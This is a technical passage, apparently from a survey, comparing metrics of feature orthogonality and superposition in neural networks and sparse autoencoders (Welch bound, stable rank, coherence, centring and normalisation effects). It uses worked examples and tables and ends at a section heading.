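- The squared eigenvalues also add up to k + k(k − 1)q, as the previous section showed. Setting this to be at least k²/d and solving for q gives

q ≥ (k − d) / (d(k − 1)).

Put another way, the participation ratio can't exceed d. In the main example the minimum q is 15,616 / (768 × 16,383) = 0.00124.

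Equality holds when all d eigenvalues equal k/d. Unit vectors with this property form a tight frame. The squared cosines between the vectors and any direction in the space then sum to k/d, so no direction is more crowded than another. Equal eigenvalues also give the stable rank its maximum value, d. Combining several orthonormal bases gives a tight frame, as with the four vectors in the plane from the previous section. The regular pentagon from the first section is also a tight frame, and its q of 0.375 equals the bound (5 − 2)/(2 × 4).

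The largest squared cosine is at least the average, so coherence is at least √q, and hence at least the square root of the Welch bound. A tight frame reaches this lower bound only if it is also equiangular, meaning that every pair has the same absolute cosine. Three vectors in the plane at 120 degrees to one another reach it, with every absolute cosine equal to 0.5. The pentagon has a coherence of 0.81, above the bound of 0.61 for five vectors in the plane. *Packings in real projective spaces* (2017) notes that evenly spaced lines are the best packing in two dimensions, so no arrangement of five directions in the plane has a coherence below 0.81.

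Equiangular tight frames are rare. In real spaces they require k ≤ d(d + 1)/2, which is 3 in the plane and 295,296 in 768 dimensions. Even within this limit they often don't exist, and *Grassmannian packings* (2022) notes that in several dimensions no real frame reaches the limit. Tight frames with only a few different absolute cosines are a good substitute. *Low-Coherence Frames from Group Fourier Matrices* (2015) shows that if c different values are equally common, the coherence is at most √c times the Welch minimum. The pentagon has two equally common values, so its coherence is below 0.87.

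Random vectors are already close to the minimum q. The ratio of the Welch bound to 1/d is (k − d)/(k − 1), so optimization can lower the q of a random dictionary by only about d/k, or 4.7 percent in the main example. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso start from random vectors and run 100 steps of gradient descent on the sum of squared cosines, and minimizing this sum also minimizes q when the columns have unit length. They note that random vectors in large spaces are already nearly orthogonal.

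Total interference can be large even when q is small. Raising one feature by δ causes a summed squared disturbance of δ²(k − 1)q on average, and the Welch bound makes this average at least δ²(k/d − 1). In the main example the minimum is 20.3δ², and random directions give 21.3δ². Each change is only about 0.036δ, but there are 16,383 of them. A wider dictionary raises the minimum, and no penalty on the cosines can push the average below it.

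The minimum and random values of the squared overlap both fall as 1/d when k is much larger than d. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) use the Welch bound to argue that overlaps between well-represented features should be about 1/√d, and compare this prediction with trained networks. Squared overlaps that fall as 1/d are consistent with both this prediction and random directions, so the scaling alone does not show that a network has packed its features efficiently.

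### The same threshold at different widths

A fixed threshold ε becomes easier to meet as the width d grows, because cosines between random vectors shrink as 1/√d. The table applies ε = 0.1 to 16,384 random vectors at three widths. The largest, 2,304, is the width of Gemma 2 2B, the language model in which Miller and colleagues tested their orthogonality penalty.

| d | ε = 0.1 in standard deviations | Share of pairs above ε | Number of pairs above ε |
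|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 1.6 | 11% | about 15 million |
| 768 | 2.77 | 0.56% | about 750,000 |
| 2,304 | 4.8 | 0.00016% | about 200 |

For random vectors, tripling the width from 768 to 2,304 reduces the number of pairs above the 0.1 threshold by a factor of more than 3,000. A dictionary with 0.5 percent of pairs above 0.1 is therefore about as orthogonal as random vectors at width 768, but has thousands of times more overlapping pairs than random vectors at width 2,304. The equivalent threshold at width 2,304 is 0.1/√3 ≈ 0.058, because both thresholds are 2.77 standard deviations at their respective widths.

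For activation patterns, the number of inputs n takes the place of d. Two independent patterns with mean zero have a typical correlation of 1/√n, so the same network can look more orthogonal when researchers run it on more inputs.

### How many vectors fit below a threshold

The usual argument that exponentially many directions can be nearly orthogonal uses random vectors in d dimensions. The probability that two of them have an absolute cosine above ε is at most 2e^(−dε²/2), and k vectors form fewer than k²/2 pairs. If k is at most e^(dε²/4), the expected number of pairs above ε is less than one, so at least one set of k vectors has no such pairs.

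This is closely related to the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, which shows that any k points, not just orthogonal ones, can be mapped into a space with on the order of (log k)/ε² dimensions while keeping all their distances nearly unchanged. If we apply it to k orthonormal vectors and the origin, the nearly unchanged distances imply that the mapped vectors are still nearly orthogonal.

The exponential growth helps only when dε² is large. For ε = 0.1 and d = 768, e^(dε²/4) is less than 7. In *A short survey on almost orthogonal vectors*, Luisto (2025) applied the lemma itself at d = 768 with a much looser threshold of 1/3 and got a guarantee of only 13 vectors, even though 768 exactly orthogonal ones exist.

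Exact probabilities give somewhat better numbers, but how we choose the vectors matters more. With ε = 0.1 in 768 dimensions, we can draw only about 20 random vectors before we should expect a pair to overlap by more than ε. If we instead discard each new vector that overlaps too much with one we have already kept, we can keep at least about 180, because each kept vector rules out about 0.55 percent of all directions. In 2,304 dimensions, we can draw about 1,100 random vectors before expecting a failing pair, while discarding overlapping vectors lets us keep more than 600,000. *Approximation with Random Bases* (2015) uses the same count of excluded directions to estimate how many random vectors will all be nearly orthogonal.

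Luisto did much better at width 768 by numerical optimization. The method treats the vectors and their opposites as points that repel one another, with a force that rises steeply at short distances, and moves them until they spread out. It produced 8,000 vectors with no absolute cosine above 0.082. In a random set of this size, the largest absolute cosine would be about 0.20. The Welch minimum is 0.034, so the optimized set may still be far from the best possible one.

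Exact constructions exist for some dimensions. Two orthonormal bases of a d-dimensional space are mutually unbiased if every vector in one has the same absolute cosine, 1/√d, with every vector in the other. A real space has at most d/2 + 1 such bases, and *Real Mutually Unbiased Bases* describes a construction that reaches this number when d is a power of 4. *Association schemes related to universally optimal configurations* (2008) shows how to build them from a family of error-correcting codes called Kerdock codes. In 256 dimensions this gives 129 bases, or 33,024 vectors, and the absolute cosine between any two distinct vectors is 0 or 1/16 = 0.0625.

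Comparing this set with 33,024 random vectors in the same space shows what the metrics can and can't detect:

| Metric | Mutually unbiased bases | Random vectors |
|---|---|---|
| q | 0.00388 | 0.00391 |
| Mean absolute cosine | 0.062 | 0.050 |
| Share of pairs above 0.1 | 0 | 11% |
| Mean maximum cosine | 0.0625 | 0.26 |
| Coherence | 0.0625 | 0.36 |

The two sets have almost the same q, and the random set has a lower mean absolute cosine because many of its cosines are very close to zero. Only metrics that depend on larger overlaps show how much better the constructed set is.

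Upper limits on the number of vectors are much less precise. When ε is below 1/√d, the Welch bound gives a firm limit. For example, at most 2,484 vectors in 768 dimensions can have all their pairwise absolute cosines at or below 0.03. Above 1/√d, which is 0.036 here, the bound sets no limit. Welch also derived bounds from higher powers of the cosines, but the next of these only applies to sets of more than 295,296 vectors. Luisto calculated a limit of about 10¹³⁴ vectors for ε = 0.1 from the surface area that each vector occupies on the sphere. The same calculation allows 10¹¹⁶ exactly orthogonal vectors, although the true maximum is 768.

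Mathematicians have made more progress on how the required dimension grows. Jain (2026), in *The Sharp Dimension Bound in the Johnson–Lindenstrauss Lemma*, proves that any k points fit into a constant times log(2 + ε²k)/ε² dimensions while preserving their distances to within a factor of 1 + ε. Earlier work had shown that some sets of points need this many dimensions, up to the constant. The proof does not specify the constant, so it gives no count for a particular width such as 768. Nearly orthogonal vectors may need fewer dimensions than the hardest sets of points. For example, mutually unbiased bases fit about d²/2 vectors into d = 1/ε² dimensions, without the logarithmic factor.

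### Why the mean maximum cosine grows with the number of features

Adding random features leaves q at 1/d, because each new pair comes from the same distribution as the old ones. The mean maximum cosine goes up, because each feature now has more chances of a close neighbour. The number of other features whose absolute cosine with a given feature exceeds x is roughly k·e^(−dx²/2), ignoring factors that change slowly. This falls to one at

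x ≈ √(2 ln k / d),

which is therefore the approximate size of the largest cosine. For coherence, the relevant number is about k²/2 pairs instead of k neighbours, which gives √(4 ln k / d). This agrees with the leading term that Cai and colleagues prove for the smallest angle in a random set.

In the main example these approximations give 0.16 and 0.22, slightly above the exact values of 0.15 and 0.21. With 100 times as many features in the same 768 dimensions, the mean maximum cosine would be only about 0.18. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso calculate this mean exactly, using the fact that the squared cosine of two random unit vectors follows a beta distribution. They also print an approximation, √(ln k / d), which lacks the factor of 2 and gives 0.11 for their benchmark.

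They use the exact formula to estimate how much superposition a large model would need. Even with 10 trillion random features, the mean maximum cosine falls below 0.1 once the space has about 6,000 dimensions. Their benchmark's value of 0.15 roughly matches that of a billion features in 2,000 dimensions, so by this measure a small artificial dictionary can be more crowded than a large language model with far more features. The estimate assumes that a model's features point in random directions. Related features that lie close together would raise the mean maximum cosine.

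The examples above show that vectors can be placed with a much lower mean maximum cosine than random placement gives. Luisto's 8,000 vectors have a mean maximum of at most 0.082, whereas 8,000 random vectors in 768 dimensions have about 0.14. For the mutually unbiased bases, the gap is a factor of four. These results contradict another statement by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, that the best possible placement would give essentially the same mean maximum cosine as random placement at any practical width. Random placement is nearly optimal for q, but it leaves many close pairs that a better placement would avoid.

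### Reporting scores against the references

Papers should report k and d with every score, along with the value for random vectors with the same k and d. For q, the simplest way to show this comparison is to multiply by d. Random directions then score 1, and the minimum is (k − d)/(k − 1), which is 0.95 in the main example. A product of 3 means that the average squared overlap is three times the value expected by chance. The product is also high when features are random but occupy only part of the space. Random directions confined to 100 of the 768 dimensions, for example, would score 7.7.

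Thresholds are easier to compare when written as multiples of 1/√d. At any large width, about 0.27 percent of random pairs have an absolute cosine above 3/√d. For stable rank, the random value from the formula and the maximum of d are both useful reference points. For the mean maximum cosine and coherence, generating random vectors with the same k and d is safer than relying on the approximations.

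The 2,000-column dictionary from the previous section, with its stable rank of 5.89, is far from random. If its columns have 768 dimensions, like DINOv2's activations, random directions would give a stable rank of about 293, and the dictionary's q must be more than 20 times the random value.

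## How the metrics can contradict one another

The metrics disagree even on small, simple sets of vectors. Each of these five sets has 100 unit vectors in 100 dimensions:

- Uniform: all 4,950 pairs have a cosine of 0.1.
- Duplicates: 50 mutually orthogonal vectors, with two copies of each.
- Opposites: the same 50 vectors, each paired with its negative.
- Ten copies: one vector repeated ten times, plus 90 vectors orthogonal to it and to one another.
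- Two halves: 50 vectors in each half, with cosine 0.1 within a half and −0.1 between halves.

The last column of the table gives approximate values for 100 random directions.

| Metric | Uniform | Duplicates | Opposites | Ten copies | Two halves | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable rank | 9.2 | 50 | 50 | 10 | 9.2 | 25 |
| Mean cosine, signed | 0.1 | 0.0101 | −0.0101 | 0.0091 | −0.0010 | 0 |
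| Mean cosine, absolute | 0.1 | 0.0101 | 0.0101 | 0.0091 | 0.1 | 0.08 |
| Squared Gram correlation, q | 0.0100 | 0.0101 | 0.0101 | 0.0091 | 0.0100 | 0.0100 |
| Near-orthogonal fraction, ε = 0.1 | 100% | 99.0% | 99.0% | 99.1% | 100% | 68% |
| Coherence | 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.37 |
| Mean maximum cosine | 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.27 |
| Participation ratio | 50.3 | 50 | 50 | 52.6 | 50.3 | 50 |
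| Effective rank of G | 84.7 | 50 | 50 | 79.4 | 84.7 | 61 |
| Ordinary rank | 100 | 50 | 50 | 91 | 100 | 100 |

All five sets have about the same q as random directions, so comparing q with its random value would not flag any of them. The participation ratio depends only on q and k, so it is nearly constant too. But the duplicates score more than five times better than the uniform set on stable rank and ten times worse on coherence.

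### Deriving the entries

In the uniform set, each row of the Gram matrix G contains a 1 and 99 entries of 0.1, so each row adds up to 10.9. Multiplying G by a vector of ones gives 10.9 times that vector, so 10.9 is an eigenvalue. Multiplying G by any vector whose entries add up to zero gives 0.9 times that vector, so the other 99 eigenvalues are all 0.9. The stable rank is therefore 100/10.9 = 9.2. The squared eigenvalues add up to 199, so the participation ratio is 10,000/199 = 50.3.

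For the duplicates, G consists of fifty 2 × 2 blocks of ones, with zeros elsewhere. Each block has eigenvalues 2 and 0, so the stable rank is 100/2 = 50. Only 50 of the 4,950 pairs overlap, each with a cosine of 1, so both means and q equal 50/4,950 ≈ 0.0101.

The ten copies form a single 10 × 10 block of ones, with one eigenvalue of 10 and nine of 0. The other 90 vectors each add an eigenvalue of 1, so the stable rank is 100/10 = 10. Only 45 of the 4,950 pairs overlap, so q is 0.0091. The largest cosine is 1 for each of the ten copies and 0 for each of the other 90 vectors, so the mean maximum cosine is 0.1, the same as in the uniform set.

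We can get the other two sets by reversing vectors, which changes only the signed mean. Reversing one vector in each duplicate pair gives the opposites, and reversing half the vectors in the uniform set gives the two halves. The two halves have 2,450 pairs at 0.1 and 2,500 at −0.1. These add up to −5, so the signed mean is −5/4,950, or about −0.001.

### Why sets with the same q behave differently

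Suppose we pick a feature at random, raise its strength by δ, and read the other features with dot products. In the uniform set, all 99 other readings change by 0.1δ. Among the duplicates, only one other reading changes, by δ. With the ten copies, there is a 10 percent chance that nine other readings change by δ, and otherwise none change. On average, the squared changes add up to 0.99δ², δ² and 0.9δ², which is why q is nearly the same for all three.

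The near-orthogonal fraction doesn't distinguish them either. It is at least 99 percent for all five sets, compared with 68 percent for random directions, which contain no duplicates. It is also very sensitive to the threshold here, since lowering ε from 0.1 to 0.099 reduces the uniform set's fraction from 100 percent to zero.

The uniform set and the two halves differ only in sign, but this matters when several features are active at once. If ten features are active at strength 1 in the uniform set, every absent feature has a reading of 1, the same as an active feature would have without interference. In the two halves, if the ten active features are chosen at random, their positive and negative contributions mostly cancel, so the absent features' readings average about zero, with a standard deviation of 0.3.

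*Two are better than one* (Bajwa, Calderbank and Mixon, 2011) uses a metric that detects this difference. The metric, average coherence, is the largest absolute value of any vector's average cosine with the others. It is 0.1 for the uniform set and 0.001 for the two halves. For the ten copies it is 0.091, ten times the signed mean, because it depends on the vector with the largest average.

They also give an algorithm that lowers average coherence by reversing vectors. This is harmless in their setting, where the strengths to be recovered can have either sign. In an SAE with nonnegative strengths, reversing a decoder column would make the feature shift activations in the wrong direction.

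### Which overlaps a decoder can undo

Overlapping features may still be easy to read with a better decoder. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the overlap between features from the error in recovering their strengths. For uncorrelated features with mean zero and variance σ², reading each feature along its own direction gives a total expected squared error of k(k − 1)qσ². This error is 99σ² for the uniform set, 100σ² for the duplicates and 90σ² for the ten copies.

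The readout can also use other directions. Shi and colleagues show that the best linear readout then has an error of σ² times the difference between the number of features and the rank, which is zero for the uniform set, 50σ² for the duplicates and 9σ² for the ten copies. The uniform set's vectors are linearly independent, so suitable reading directions recover every strength exactly. If the activations are noisy, the total noise variance in these readings is only about 10 percent higher than with an orthonormal set. For each duplicated pair, the activation vector contains only the sum of the two strengths, so no readout can separate them.

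Nonlinear decoders can also separate many of the features that point in opposite directions. Shi and colleagues analyze two such features. Each is independently on, at strength 1, with probability p, and otherwise off. A ReLU decoder makes an error only when both features are on. It explains a fraction 1 − p/(1 − p) of each feature's variance, or about 95 percent when p is 0.05. The best linear decoder explains only half for any p.

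No decoder can recover more than half the variance of two duplicate features, because when exactly one of them is on, the activation vector is no help in identifying which. Duplicates and opposites therefore differ greatly in how much information they keep, but the table distinguishes them only by their signed mean, which is 0.0101 for duplicates and −0.0101 for opposites.

*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* describes small ReLU networks trained to compress 12 features whose correlations followed a cycle. With 6 to 10 dimensions, the networks arranged the features in opposite pairs. With fewer than 6, they arranged them in a circle, where the overlap between correlated features helped reconstruction. An overlap score cannot distinguish this helpful overlap from interference.

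### Which features share which subspace

Eigenvalues show how unevenly a set of features fills the space, but not which features cause the unevenness. *Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer et al., 2026) keeps that information by recording where each feature lies relative to the eigenvectors.

Ivanov and colleagues illustrate the method with five features in three dimensions. "Rock", "paper" and "scissors" point 120 degrees apart in a plane, while "heads" and "tails" point in opposite directions along the remaining axis. The Gram matrix shows two blocks if the columns of D are in this order, but shuffling the columns scatters the blocks. Shuffling does not change DDᵀ, which they call the frame operator. DDᵀ has an eigenvalue of 1.5 for every direction in the plane and 2 along the axis. The plane and the axis are its eigenspaces, meaning the sets of directions that share an eigenvalue.

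For each feature, the spectral measure gives the fraction of its squared length that lies in each eigenspace. "Rock" lies entirely in the plane and "heads" entirely on the axis. Different eigenspaces are orthogonal, so two features can overlap only through their components in the same eigenspace. The five vectors have a stable rank of 2.5 and a q of 0.175, but neither number indicates that they form two independent groups.

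Sets with identical eigenvalues can have very different spectral measures, which describe how each vector's squared length is divided among the eigenspaces. The ten-copies set has one eigenvalue of 10, ninety of 1 and nine of 0. Another set of 100 unit vectors has the same eigenvalues if we choose a constant vector and sine and cosine waves as the eigenvectors of G. Every vector in this new set has 10 percent of its squared length along the direction with eigenvalue 10. In the ten-copies set, ten vectors lie entirely along that direction and the other ninety are orthogonal to it. The two sets have the same stable rank, participation ratio, effective rank and q, but the coherence is 1 for the ten-copies set and at most 0.18 for the new set.

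The spectral measure also determines a feature's dimensionality, which Elhage and colleagues introduced for their small networks. For unit vectors, dimensionality is one divided by the sum of the feature's squared cosines with every feature, including itself. Each duplicate has a dimensionality of 0.5 because two features share one dimension. In the ten-copies set, each copy has a dimensionality of 0.1 and every other vector has a dimensionality of 1.

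The rank of D is the upper limit on the sum of these dimensionalities. Ivanov and colleagues prove that when the sum reaches this limit, each feature lies within a single eigenspace. The duplicates reach it, with a total of 50, and so do the ten copies, with 91. The uniform set has a rank of 100 but a total of only 50.3, because each of its vectors has 10.9 percent of its squared length along the shared direction and the rest in the other eigenspace.

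Ivanov and colleagues trained 3,200 small networks, each with 1,024 features in 16 to 512 dimensions. The totals were close to the limit in every network, with the largest gaps when features were rarely active. They have checked only small networks, so we don't know whether features in a large language model also separate into eigenspaces.

Spectral measures lose some information too. All 50 duplicate pairs have the same eigenvalue, so they share one 50-dimensional eigenspace, and the measure does not show which vectors form a pair. Flipping a vector's sign leaves DDᵀ unchanged, so the measure cannot distinguish duplicates from opposites. The full Gram matrix determines the arrangement of the vectors up to rotation and reflection.

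Even the full arrangement doesn't explain why features share a subspace. Ivanov and colleagues distinguish related concepts, such as the days of the week, from unrelated ones that share dimensions because they rarely occur together, such as marine biology and abstract algebra. Telling these cases apart requires data on what the features represent and when they are active.

### Choosing a metric

| Question | Metric | What to check beside it |
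|---|---|---|
| Are some features redundant? | Number of features with a cosine above about 0.9 with another feature | How active these features are, and on which inputs |
| Do many features share a direction? | Stable rank, compared with random vectors for the same k and d | Each feature's cosine with the most crowded direction |
| How much interference is typical? | (k − 1)q | Absolute mean cosine, and which features are active together |
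| How bad can interference get? | Coherence times the number of active features | The sum of each feature's largest absolute cosines |

Counting near-duplicates is a better way to measure redundancy than taking an average. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025), some SAEs had between 10 and 100 features with a cosine above 0.97 to their nearest neighbour, while most features had no such neighbour. Suppose 100 of the 16,384 random features in the previous section's main example formed 50 such pairs. They would add only about 0.00000035 to a q of 0.0013 and raise the mean maximum cosine from 0.150 to about 0.155. The count should use signed cosines, since features that point in opposite directions are not duplicates.

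The count should also reflect how active each feature is. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) evaluated hundreds of SAEs and found that the features contributing most to the total activation were more redundant. In the median SAE, the ten features that fired most often, out of thousands, supplied 7.8 percent of the activation on an average input. An average that weights all features equally can hide this redundancy. For example, if the ten copies supplied half of all activity, weighting each pair by the product of its features' shares would raise q from 0.0091 to 0.23.

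Near-duplicates may also be parts of a single feature that needs more than one dimension. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, show that the language model Mistral-7B represents the months as a ring, and that an SAE splits this ring mainly among 12 features. They prove that when an SAE can activate fewer directions at once than a feature has dimensions, the total number of directions it needs grows without limit as the allowed error shrinks. An SAE that activates one direction at a time, with nonnegative strength, needs 63 evenly spaced directions to reconstruct a full circle with less than 5 percent error, and neighbouring directions then have a cosine of 0.995. Deleting some of these as duplicates would make the reconstruction worse.

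A low stable rank shows that one direction is crowded, but not whether many features each contribute a little or a few contribute a lot. Each feature's cosine with that direction distinguishes these cases. The direction is the eigenvector of DDᵀ with the largest eigenvalue, which the power iteration used to compute stable rank already finds. In the uniform set, every feature has a cosine of 0.33 with it. In the two-halves set, the cosines are 0.33 for one half and −0.33 for the other. In the ten-copies set, ten features have a cosine of 1 and the rest have 0.

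For typical interference, dividing the square of the mean absolute cosine by q shows how evenly the overlap is spread across pairs. The ratio is 1 when every pair overlaps equally, about 0.64 for random directions, and 0.01 for both the duplicates and the ten copies. A very low ratio means a small share of pairs accounts for most of q. Treating (k − 1)q as typical interference also assumes that features are active independently. If overlapping features are often active together, their contributions can add or cancel, as in the uniform set and the two halves.

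Shi and colleagues note that if at most K features are active, with strengths between −1 and 1, the interference with any reading is at most K times the coherence. This worst-case limit can be far too high. With ten other features active, it is 1 for the uniform set and 10 for both the duplicates and the ten copies, but each duplicate overlaps with only one other feature, so its interference can't exceed 1. Summing the ten largest absolute off-diagonal cosines in each feature's row of G gives exact limits of 1 for both the uniform set and the duplicates, and 9 for the ten copies.

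## What centring and column normalisation do to the numbers

Before computing an orthogonality metric, researchers often subtract a mean from the vectors, rescale every column to length one, or both. These steps can change the stable rank by a factor of 50 without any change to the network. "Centring" can mean subtracting either the average feature vector or each unit's average over the inputs.

### Subtracting the mean feature vector

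For feature directions, centring subtracts the average column of D from every column. The average of the 100 unit vectors from the previous section, whose pairwise cosines are all 0.1, has a squared length of 0.109, and its inner product with each vector is also 0.109. Subtracting it changes every inner product between different vectors from 0.1 to −0.009 and every squared length from 1 to 0.891, so every cosine becomes −0.009/0.891 = −1/99. The Gram matrix's eigenvalue of 10.9 becomes 0 and the other 99 stay at 0.9, which raises the stable rank from 9.2 to 99.

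An orthonormal set of 100 vectors ends up in the same arrangement. Its average has a squared length of 0.01, and subtracting it changes every cosine from 0 to −0.01/0.99, which is again −1/99. The cosines become slightly negative because centred vectors must sum to zero. The result would be the same if all the cosines had started at 0.9, so centred cosines can't distinguish perpendicular features from features that all point in similar directions.

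Centring does not remove a shared direction if half the features point one way along it and half point the opposite way. In the two-halves set, the average vector has no component along the most crowded direction, so centring only changes the stable rank from 9.2 to 9.1.

Whether to centre directions depends on how the features will be read. In the earlier example with ten active features in the all-0.1 set, every absent feature had a reading of 1. Reading along the centred directions instead gives −0.09 for absent features and 0.81 for active ones. Centred cosines are informative about this centred readout but provide little information about interventions, because adding a feature to the activation vector still moves that vector along the shared direction, and later layers may respond to that.

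Rescaling the vectors after centring can also lose useful information. Wen, Lee and Choi (2027), in *Centering before Pruning*, studied LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that converts an image into several hundred vectors called visual tokens. Pruning methods save computation by keeping a few tokens with low cosines to one another. The raw tokens had an average pairwise cosine of 0.37, and 2.3 percent of pairs had a negative cosine. Subtracting the image's average token from each one left 32 percent of pairs with a cosine below −0.5.

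The centred cosines separated the tokens much better, but pruning with them gave worse results on most benchmarks when 32 tokens were kept. Wen and colleagues explain that subtracting the average leaves little of a token that was close to it, and rescaling then gives that small remainder as much weight as a large one. Their method uses centred cosines to compare tokens and a separate score, computed from the raw vectors, to favour tokens that stand out from the rest of the image.

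### Subtracting each unit's mean over inputs

For activation patterns, centring subtracts each column's average from that column of X. This matters a great deal for ReLU units because their outputs are never negative, so two columns can have a large positive inner product even if the units are unrelated.

Suppose each unit applies a ReLU to its own independent normal variable with mean 0 and variance 1. The average output is 1/√(2π), about 0.40, and the average squared output is 1/2. Over many inputs, the uncentred cosine between two units is the product of their average outputs divided by the average squared output:

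cosine = (1/(2π)) / (1/2) = 1/π ≈ 0.32.

All pairs have this cosine, so the stable rank of k units is k / (1 + (k − 1)/π), which is below π (about 3.14) for any number of units. After centring, the units are uncorrelated. The table compares the results with and without centring for 1,000 units and a very large number of inputs, with all columns rescaled to length one.

| Metric | Uncentred | Centred |
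|---|---|---|
| Mean cosine | 0.32 | 0 |
| Squared Gram correlation, q | 0.10 | 0 |
| Near-orthogonal fraction, ε = 0.1 | 0% | 100% |
| Stable rank | 3.1 | 1,000 |
| Participation ratio | 9.8 | 1,000 |

Centring makes less difference to units that are rarely active. If two independent units are each on, at strength 1, for a fraction p of inputs, their uncentred cosine is p and their correlation is 0. If they are never on together, the cosine is 0 and the correlation is −p/(1 − p). For units active on 1 percent of inputs, centring changes the result by about 0.01 in both cases. For units active half the time, it changes the result by 0.5 if they are independent and by 1 if they are never on together.

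### Does the mean explain low stable rank in real networks?

*When do spectral gradient updates help in deep learning?* (Davis and Drusvyatskiy, 2025) proves a more general version of the ReLU result. With many inputs, the stable rank of a layer's uncentred activations is at most the average squared length of the activation vectors divided by the squared length of their average. For ReLU units with mean-zero, normally distributed inputs, this ratio is π whatever the weights are, so the units don't need to be independent. For squared ReLU units, which square the positive part, the ratio is 6.

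They also tracked stable rank while training a small language model based on the NanoGPT code. The stable rank of the hidden units' outputs in each block's feed-forward network (MLP) stayed far below its maximum of 3,072 throughout training.

Davis and Drusvyatskiy attribute the low stable rank to a single very large eigenvalue aligned with the average activation vector, and add that it need not carry any information relevant to the task. They contrast this with SwiGLU, an activation function that multiplies two signals together. With random weights, its outputs average close to zero, and their stable rank grows in proportion to the layer's width.

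The proofs support this explanation for random weights and for some simple layers with arbitrary weights. The evidence is weaker for the trained language model, because training could concentrate activity in a few directions for other reasons. The NanoGPT measurements used uncentred activations, which mix the two effects. Centring the same activations and measuring them again would separate the effects. Until then, a stable rank of 3 in raw ReLU activations is not evidence that the units have become redundant, since unrelated units give the same value.

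Uncentred stable rank was still the right choice for their question, which was when optimizers such as Muon, which even out the singular values of each weight update, should improve on ordinary gradient descent. The answer depends on the activations that the weights multiply, including the activations' mean. Someone asking whether units respond to different things should centre first, because a constant offset carries no information about differences between inputs.

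### Rescaling columns to length one

Stable rank depends on the lengths of the columns, while the cosines between them don't. Suppose 100 columns are mutually orthogonal, one with length 10 and the other 99 with length 1. The squared Frobenius norm is 100 + 99 = 199 and the largest eigenvalue of the Gram matrix is 100, so the stable rank is 1.99. Rescaling the long column to length 1 raises the stable rank to 100, but the cosine between every pair of columns stays at 0.

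Rescaling the columns to unit length raises the participation ratio from 3.9 to 100. The identity that links the participation ratio to q holds only for unit columns, so using it before the rescaling would wrongly give 100. A low stable rank therefore shows overlap only if the columns have similar lengths.

Unequal column norms also lower the stable rank in the NanoGPT run. The model's input can be written as a matrix with one column per vocabulary token, with a 1 at each position where that token occurs in the text and 0 elsewhere. Two tokens never occupy the same position, so the columns are exactly orthogonal, but Davis and Drusvyatskiy measured a stable rank of about 26. For this matrix, stable rank is the total number of tokens in the text divided by the count of the most common one, so the most common token must make up about 4 percent of the text. Normalising the columns would raise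 the stable rank to the number of distinct tokens in the text.

Normalisation has the opposite problem when some units are barely active. Suppose a layer has ten units with identical activation patterns and 90 units that produce only independent noise a thousand times weaker. The raw stable rank is 1.00, correctly reflecting that nearly all the activity follows one pattern. After normalisation, the noise counts as much as the signal, and the columns are close to the ten-copies set from the previous section. The stable rank rises to about 10, and with enough inputs more than 99 percent of pairs count as near-orthogonal at a threshold of 0.1.

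A dead unit, which outputs zero on every input, has no direction and cannot be normalised. Some programs add a tiny constant to each length to avoid dividing by zero. The unit's column then stays at zero and counts as orthogonal to every other column, so dead units can improve a layer's average orthogonality score. With centring, the same happens to a unit that always outputs the same nonzero value.

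Rarely active units occasionally have large cosines by chance. If two units each fire on 3 of 10,000 inputs, their cosine will usually be 0. But if they both fire on one of the same inputs, and the activations are equally strong, the cosine is 1/3. The chance of such an overlap is about 0.09 percent per pair, but 1,000 such units form 499,500 pairs, so we should expect about 450 pairs to overlap. These would make the coherence look alarmingly high even if the units were independent.

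### The minimum correlation that a finite sample produces

With n inputs, unrelated units have a typical correlation of about 1/√n, as noted earlier. Karasan (2026), in *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations*, gives an exact result for units whose values have been shuffled. Shuffling each column of X independently keeps every unit's values but removes any relationship between units. If the columns are centred and have length one, the average squared correlation after shuffling is expected to be

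1/(n − 1).

This holds for any distribution of values. With two inputs, for example, a correlation can only be 1 or −1, so its square is always 1.

The effect is large for small samples. Karasan's experiments use texts of at most 192 tokens, and one of the models has 896 units per layer. If all 896 units were unrelated, a 192-token text would give a q of about 0.0052 and a participation ratio of only 158. About 17 percent of pairs would have a correlation above 0.1 in absolute value, assuming roughly normal values. The baseline for a measured q is therefore 1/(n − 1), and the baseline for a participation ratio is the value implied by q = 1/(n − 1).

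The formula gives only an average. For rarely active units, the same average comes from many correlations near zero and a few large ones, as in the example above. Shuffling the columns and recomputing the metric gives a better reference for coherence or the near-orthogonal fraction.

### The order of the two operations

The order of centring and normalisation does not affect the cosines between activation patterns, because each column is processed separately, but it does affect the column lengths. Suppose two uncorrelated units both have a standard deviation of 1, but one has a mean of 10 and the other a mean of 0. If we centre first and then normalise, both columns have length 1 and the stable rank is 2. If we normalise first, both columns start with length 1, but centring then reduces the one with the large mean to a length of about 0.1, and the stable rank is 1.01.

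For feature directions, the order changes the cosines as well, because longer columns contribute more to the average vector. The 100 orthogonal columns with one of length 10 show how much:

| Order | Cosine of the long column with the others | Cosine among the others | Stable rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalise, then centre | −0.0101 | −0.0101 | 99 |
| Centre, then normalise | −0.10 | −0.0001 | 50 |

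If we centre first, the long column adds 0.1 to the average vector in its own direction. Subtracting the average then gives each of the other 99 columns a component of −0.1 in that direction, which tilts them all the same way. Neither order preserves the original cosines of zero.

Few studies compare raw and standardised scores on the same task. Arcos-Holzinger, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *LAYERSCOPE*, used such scores to choose the best layer in each of seven video and multimodal models without using labels. They made 21 comparisons on classification and clustering tasks and measured regret, the gap in performance between the chosen layer and the best one.

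| Way of choosing the layer | Average regret |
|---|---|
| Highest RankMe, an effective rank of the raw activations | 1.43% |
| Always the final layer | 2.49% |
| Highest effective rank after centring and standardising each unit | 3.99% |

In this test the raw score did better than always using the final layer, and the standardised score did worse. But Arcos-Holzinger and colleagues computed RankMe from the singular values and the other score from their squares, so standardisation may not explain the whole difference. The test was also about predicting performance, and a raw score could be useful for that because it includes the mean and the lengths, even though including them makes it a poorer measure of orthogonality.

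### Comparing inputs instead of features

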